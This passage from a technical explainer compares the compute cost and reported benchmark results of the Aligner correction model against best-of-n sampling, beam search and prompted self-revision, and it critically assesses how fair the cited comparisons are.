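An operator could instead spend the computation on generating more drafts and choosing the best (best-of-n), or on having the base model revise its own draft (self-revision). The next table continues the earlier example. For best-of-n, it assumes that a 7B reward model scores the drafts. For self-revision, it assumes that the base model still has its computation for the question and draft cached, reads a 50-token request and writes a 200-token revision.

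| Method | Added to a 7B base model | Added to a 70B base model |
|---|---|---|
| 7B corrector | 7 trillion | 7 trillion |
| One self-revision | 3.5 trillion | 35 trillion |
| Best-of-5 | 32 trillion | 158 trillion |
| Best-of-10 | 67 trillion | 351 trillion |

Best-of-n uses by far the most compute, but its drafts can run in parallel, so it needn't take much longer than one draft. Self-revision uses less compute than a corrector when the base model is small, but five times as much when it is large.

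Ji and colleagues compared Aligner's corrections with best-of-5, best-of-10 and beam search on eight open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Beam search keeps several partial answers at once and searches for the answer with the highest probability under the base model. The table shows Aligner's average net win rates over each method.

| Test | Over best-of-5 | Over best-of-10 | Over beam search |
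|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, helpfulness | +12.0% | +12.3% | +24.0% |
| BeaverTails, harmlessness | +13.1% | +14.5% | +19.9% |
| HarmfulQA, helpfulness | +14.7% | +18.7% | +27.9% |
| HarmfulQA, harmlessness | +18.8% | +19.0% | +20.3% |
| Emotional conversations, empathy | +68.7% | +71.5% | +72.6% |
| TruthfulQA, reliability | +19.8% | +21.6% | +17.8% |

The comparison doesn't give each method equal computation, and if the scorer was anything like the one assumed above, best-of-n used much more than Aligner. Beating it would be impressive if the scorer chose well among the drafts, but the account of the experiment doesn't name the scorer, and the results suggest it was a poor one. Aligner's lead is larger over best-of-10 than over best-of-5 in every row, although ten drafts should be harder to beat than five when the scorer shares the judge's preferences. Beam search is also a weak opponent,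 because the most probable answer need not be one that people like, and a model without safety training may well assign the highest probability to a harmful answer.

Prompted self-revision did better. Ji and colleagues tested two versions. One used the revision prompts from Constitutional AI, which have a model criticise and rewrite its answers according to written principles, but skipped the training that normally follows. The other, Self-Critique, also asks a model to criticise its own answer. The figures are net win rates over the original answers, with helpfulness first and harmlessness second.

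| Base model | Constitutional AI prompts | Self-Critique | Aligner-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +20.0% / +9.7% | +26.6% / +15.3% | +17.5% / +26.9% |
| Alpaca2-7B | +20.0% / +24.1% | +30.1% / +14.4% | +36.6% / +58.9% |
| Beaver-7B | +5.0% / +7.7% | +12.8% / −11.6% | +15.4% / +9.0% |
| Llama2-13B-Chat | −0.5% / +27.4% | +15.0% / +11.1% | +17.8% / +19.5% |

Aligner leads in six of the eight comparisons. The Alpaca2-7B row is doubtful because Aligner's two figures match the main results' averages for a different model, Alpaca-7B. For GPT-4, both kinds of prompting improved helpfulness more than Aligner did, but Aligner improved harmlessness more. For Llama2-13B-Chat, the Constitutional AI prompts gave the largest gain in harmlessness.

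GPT-4 was by far the strongest of the four models, and the only one for which prompted self-revision beat the corrector on helpfulness. A strong model can often identify what is missing from its answer and has the knowledge to add it, while a 7B corrector is limited to its own knowledge. If that explains the result, self-revision should compare even better with a 7B corrector on models stronger than GPT-4. Self-revision also removes the need to train or host a second model, but every revision then runs at the large model's price and speed.
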